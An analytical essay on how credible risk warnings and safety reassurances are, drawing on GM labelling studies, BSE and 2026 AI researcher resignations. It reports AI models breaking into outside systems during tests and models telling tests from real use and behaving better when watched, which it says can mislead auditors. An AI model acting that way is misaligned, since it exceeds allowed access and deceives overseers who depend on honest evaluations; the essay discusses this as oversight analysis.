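Britain's main remedy after BSE was to move responsibility for food safety from the agriculture ministry, which many people regarded as a promoter of the industry, to a new Food Standards Agency. *More than a Food Fight*, a 2001 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the agency decided its policies in public, took questions at its meetings and published its risk assessments whatever ministers then did. These rules make it harder to approve a dangerous product quietly, so they ought to make approval more credible. The essay appeared too early to show whether people trusted the agency more.

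Labels provide better data. Vermont is the only American state to have enforced its own GM labelling law. The law took effect on 1 July 2016 and a federal law overrode it four weeks later, though many packets kept their labels for months. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared attitudes in Vermont with those in the rest of the country before and after labelling began. Their difference-in-differences method uses the change elsewhere to estimate what would have happened in Vermont without labels. They used 7,871 survey responses on scales from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean more opposition or concern.

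| Average score | Vermont | Rest of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016 (after labelling) | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 (after labelling) | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Kolodinsky and Lusk concluded that labelling had reduced opposition by 19%. Many food companies had predicted the reverse because they thought a label would look like a warning. The result fits the idea that people are calmer about a risk they can choose to avoid. Wallheimer reports that Lusk has also suggested that shoppers saw the label on brands they already trusted and decided the ingredients must be acceptable.

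The 19% figure is fragile, however. It comes from a version of the analysis that allows for separate trends in Vermont and elsewhere, and simpler versions give an effect less than half as large. Kolodinsky and Lusk also divided the estimated fall by Vermont's score after labelling. Dividing it by the score their model predicts without labels gives a fall of 16%. The two surveys asked different questions, one about support for GM food and the other about worry over health. By March 2017 Vermont's average had almost returned to its 2014 level, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from the end of an unusually heated spring in 2016.

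Products sold to the comparison group also carried labels. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues, 2021) points out that General Mills, Kellogg's and other large companies began labelling their products nationwide that spring instead of printing separate packets for Vermont. Few people outside the state seem to have noticed, since the companies didn't advertise the change and the wording was inconspicuous.

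Adalja and colleagues studied checkout records for breakfast cereal from more than 10,000 grocery stores. Vermont's compulsory GM label had no detectable effect on demand. Shoppers who wanted to avoid GM ingredients could already look for a voluntary non-GMO label, and apparently did. The political argument over labelling had a much larger effect. About a third of the take-up of new non-GMO cereals depended on how much local people searched for the subject online, and searches rose when a state debated a labelling law, whether or not it passed. Food companies that fought labels to protect GM ingredients may therefore have increased demand for the alternatives.

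Checkout records for canned soup were less favourable to the companies. Penn State's *Mandatory labeling on genetically engineered foods may reduce customer purchases* describes a comparison of sales in Vermont with those in Oregon and Washington. Sales of soups labelled as GM fell by 5.9% while Vermont's labelling law was in force, then rose by 6% after it ended. The effect was small and short-lived, and may differ from the cereal result because the researchers studied another product and compared Vermont with other states.

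None of these researchers measured the federal label, which became mandatory in January 2022. Adalja expected it to change little in the short run, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why the New Federal GMO Food Labels Are Unlikely to Affect Sales* (2022). The federal label is easier to miss than Vermont's because companies may use a code that shoppers scan with a phone. A year after it took effect, critics complained that the labels were too small and too confusing (IPM Newsroom's *GMO food labeling has been required in the U.S. for a year*).

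The biotechnology industry launched a website called GMO Answers in July 2013. An industry spokeswoman said that people had accused companies of hiding information and that the companies would now "open the doors". Opponents called the website public relations, and journalists later published internal documents from the industry's PR firm that described a plan to build relationships with reporters. The website's answers may well have been accurate, but its owners chose what to publish, and a sceptical reader would have expected them to defend GM food whatever the evidence. Nobody seems to have shown that the website changed many minds. A compulsory label is easier to trust because a company has to print it even when it would prefer not to.

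### Companies that warn about their own product

AI companies call their current models safe enough to release, while some of their leaders and researchers warn that future models could cause human extinction. Both claims can be true, since they are about different models. The combination is still awkward, because people may ask what the companies would do if they judged a model too dangerous.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 with a long post on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed they must build such AI first because nobody else would be as careful.

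Coxon's accusation was narrower than many of the headlines. He called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, not fake (The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors but feared that it would, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His post is therefore stronger evidence of what insiders expect than of past misconduct.

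Some people suspect that talk of extinction is a way to advertise how powerful AI products are. Coxon wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt. He had left Anthropic two months before his shares were due to vest, so he gave up money to give the warning. That makes it more credible, though he told Axios that he still had shares in OpenAI.

Two senior Anthropic researchers then publicly agreed with much of his account. Evan Hubinger confirmed that people at the company really believe AI could kill everyone. He added that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making AI far more capable than people do what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on oversight, wrote, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, that more senior employees were more concerned. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are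 "gambling with our lives"* that Marks said companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Marks's explanation makes the companies' warnings more believable and their reassurances less so. If competition keeps a company building something its staff fear, it might also lead the company to release a model it had doubts about. But Anthropic's employees could say such things openly, which counts in the company's favour. Pusztai's institute had forbidden him to speak, and people who know that an organisation silences its staff can learn nothing from the staff's silence.

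*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to the Associated Press. Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". Digital Market Reports wrote that month that OpenAI had replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Robinson's departure bears more directly on the credibility of safety assurances than Coxon's, because outsiders rely on OpenAI's safety reports to judge its models.

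A promise to slow down has little credibility until a company gives something up to keep it. Both companies lost time when they paused some of their work after their models broke into outside systems during tests. Yet OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. The pause and the new training run may be compatible, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI stopped the work that mattered.

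Companies also weaken their promises by revising them, as critics accused Anthropic of doing when its October draft bill seemed to drop the standard it had set in June for overriding state laws. A company may have good reasons to revise a safety policy, since the technology changes quickly. But if it can loosen a commitment that becomes inconvenient, having kept it so far is poor evidence of what the company will do next.

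Both companies were also preparing to go public, and will have to list the risks to their business in a prospectus. A company has a legal reason to include every serious danger it can think of, so investors will learn little from seeing human extinction listed.

### When a warning does not come true

Warnings can lose credibility in the same way as reassurances. In the reverse of the worked example, a listener thinks a product has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A warning from a campaigner who warns about 95% of dangerous products and 90% of harmless ones should raise that estimate to only about 10.5%. If the campaigner warned about the same share of dangerous products but only 20% of harmless ones, the warning should raise it to about 35%. Hubinger's fear of future models deserves more attention because he also rates current ones low-risk, which shows that he does not warn about every model.

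A failed AI warning is harder to identify. A listener might give equal credence to two forecasters, one who puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 10% and one who puts it at 1%. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the listener's confidence in the first forecaster should fall only from 50% to about 48%, because both considered that the most likely outcome. If the first forecaster had said 90% instead, that confidence would fall to about 9%. Surviving until 2036 will therefore be weak evidence about whether Hubinger was right to put the risk above 10%, but people who remember only that he predicted doom may still hold it against him.

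Some insiders have made testable predictions. Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months from runaway self-improvement. A failed prediction like that should damage the engineer's credibility, but other people's only to the extent that they relied on the same reasoning.

There is little direct evidence on whether false alarms about AI make people ignore later warnings. Fortune (2026) began one article on Coxon with "Another day, another doomsday AI post", and journalists who cover the subject daily may well be tired of such posts, but the wider public did not seem to be. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four similar resignations or joint statements since 2023 that came before Coxon's, several by more senior people. Jan Leike's 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI drew 6.1 million views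 and Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post about resigning from Anthropic drew about a million, whereas Coxon's passed 100 million within days.

The size of that audience does not make Coxon more reliable than Leike. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. True and false warnings can both spread this way. Coxon also posted after months of growing anger about data centres and a summer of publicised break-ins by AI models, so his readers were more willing to listen than Leike's had been.

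The GM controversy offers no clear sign that failed alarms discredit the people who raise them. The journal that published Séralini's rat study retracted it, but his photographs of tumours still circulated. During the BSE crisis, some experts estimated that as many as 500,000 Britons could die of the human disease over 30 years, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Twenty-five years later, the known total is below 200. The estimate of 500,000 was always an upper limit, but people who remember the crisis tend to remember the false reassurance rather than the exaggerated forecast. They may judge the two errors differently because officials had told them to keep eating beef, which turned out to kill some people.

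Scientists disagree about whether too much caution did harm in the 1970s. James Watson, who shared the Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, had supported the 1974 pause in some gene-splicing experiments and the Asilomar meeting that followed. He later regretted both because he thought they had alerted the public to dangers that didn't exist and given credibility to people who deserved none. Julia Moore, who wrote the 2001 essay, thinks he was wrong because dealing openly with the risks early on created the trust that let the research continue. The later acceptance of engineered medicines fits Moore's view better, although people might have accepted useful drugs without Asilomar.

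A speaker's interests are a fairer reason to doubt a warning than one failed forecast. Company executives may gain from making AI sound powerful, and campaign groups need donations. Their warnings are more credible because researchers share the concern. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Many respondents also make their living from AI, but they had less to gain than a chief executive from exaggerating its dangers. They also answered before ChatGPT made such warnings famous.

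### Who could check the companies

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October survey in which a left-leaning polling project asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI.

| Trusted to regulate AI | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
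| A new federal agency for AI, like the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

Independent experts were the most popular choice, but more than half of the respondents left them out despite having three choices. The option also described an ideal, and any real group of experts would have names, funders and past opinions for opponents to scrutinize. Still, the preference matches the lessons of the beef and Monsanto cases, in which people stopped believing speakers who had a market to protect.

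The new state laws on audits and incident reports address some of the problems that the GM cases exposed. A developer that must report an incident within days can't spend six months deciding whether the public should know, as British officials did with BSE. An outside auditor should have less reason than the developer to call a dangerous model safe. That advantage would shrink if developers chose and paid their own auditors, because an auditor known for reporting that models are unsafe might soon lose its clients.

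The StarLink case shows a gap in these laws. Campaigners found the maize because anyone could buy a taco shell and send it to a laboratory. Nobody outside an AI company can run such a check on a model the company is still testing or uses only internally, so incident reports depend on the company noticing the problem and admitting it. Anthropic's disclosure of its own break-ins is encouraging, but outsiders cannot know how many incidents other developers missed or kept quiet. Regulators in 2000 had a similar difficulty until they obtained a test for Cry9C.

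Even a fully independent auditor could be misled by models that can tell a test from real use. Coxon told Axios that this ability is now "just a daily fact" of working with them. If models behave better when tested, an honest auditor will approve dangerous ones more often than anyone realises.

Auditors could make their approval more credible by publishing what they tested, what they could not test and which models failed. Developers may object to having failures published, and the first one would probably cause alarm and cost the developer money. But if auditors pass every model they examine, the public will not be able to tell whether the models were safe or the auditors would have passed anything.
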